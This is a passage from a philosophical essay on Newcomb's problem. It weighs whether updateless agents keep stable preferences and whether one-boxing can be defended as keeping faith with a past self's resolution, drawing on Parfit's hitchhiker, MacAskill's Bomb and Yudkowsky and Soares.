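One explanation of the whole dispute is Christiano's suggestion that looking changes what an agent cares about. An updateless agent still cares about the possibilities its observation has ruled out, so in effect it keeps its preferences stable when it learns something.

If this is right, neither a two-boxer nor an updateless agent makes a mistake in front of the million. The two-boxer wants the thousand it can see, while the updateless agent is still willing to give up a thousand here for a policy that does well across all the possibilities it cared about that morning. This would also explain why a causal agent would pay $979,010 for the device and then resent it. People who expect their preferences to change often have reason to restrain their later selves, who often have no reason to be grateful for the restraint.

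A two-boxer may object that its preferences haven't changed, since it wanted as much money as possible before it looked and still does. Someone who sees rain and picks up an umbrella has likewise learned about the weather but cares about the same things as before. The objection is hard to settle from agents' choices, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by values. An agent that assigns no probability to the box being empty makes the same choices as one that assigns it some probability but no longer cares what happens in that case.

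The account also covers only some one-boxers. A recomputed-box agent's concern narrows as Christiano describes, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, yet it usually leaves the visible thousand. It disagrees with the two-boxer about what depends on what, and that disagreement doesn't involve stable preferences.

### Keeping faith with one's past self

A different account agrees with the causal theorist that taking both boxes is the rational act for someone who can see the million, but still defends one-boxing. It holds that a person can make a single general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When they later leave the thousand, they are cooperating with the past self who made the resolution, as one might keep a promise to a friend who will never find out. They need not believe that the box would otherwise have been empty, or that anything about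 the past is still undecided.

This account appeals to anyone who pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and feels that it would be shabby not to. It also fits the way people talk about resolutions and is close to resolute choice. But it requires a lot of the past self. Newcomb's Revenge shows that a general resolution to one-box is good only if the agent is more likely to meet predictors who reward it. The resolution also has to hold when keeping it means losing much more than $1,000, as in MacAskill's Bomb, where a person who keeps it burns to death.

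The timing of a resolution also matters. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal agent that can rewrite itself will stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for those already under way. Suppose the predictor scans an agent's brain on Monday, and the agent doesn't think of making a general resolution to one-box until Tuesday. A causal agent will exclude Monday's scan from the resolution, because including it could only cause the agent to lose money. If it finds the million on Wednesday, it can take both boxes without breaking its resolution, whereas a functional agent would still leave the thousand.

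Loyalty to a past self also gives no reason to someone who never made a resolution, like the unconscious traveller who promised nothing. They can ask what they would have resolved, but they would then be honouring the wishes of an imagined past self.
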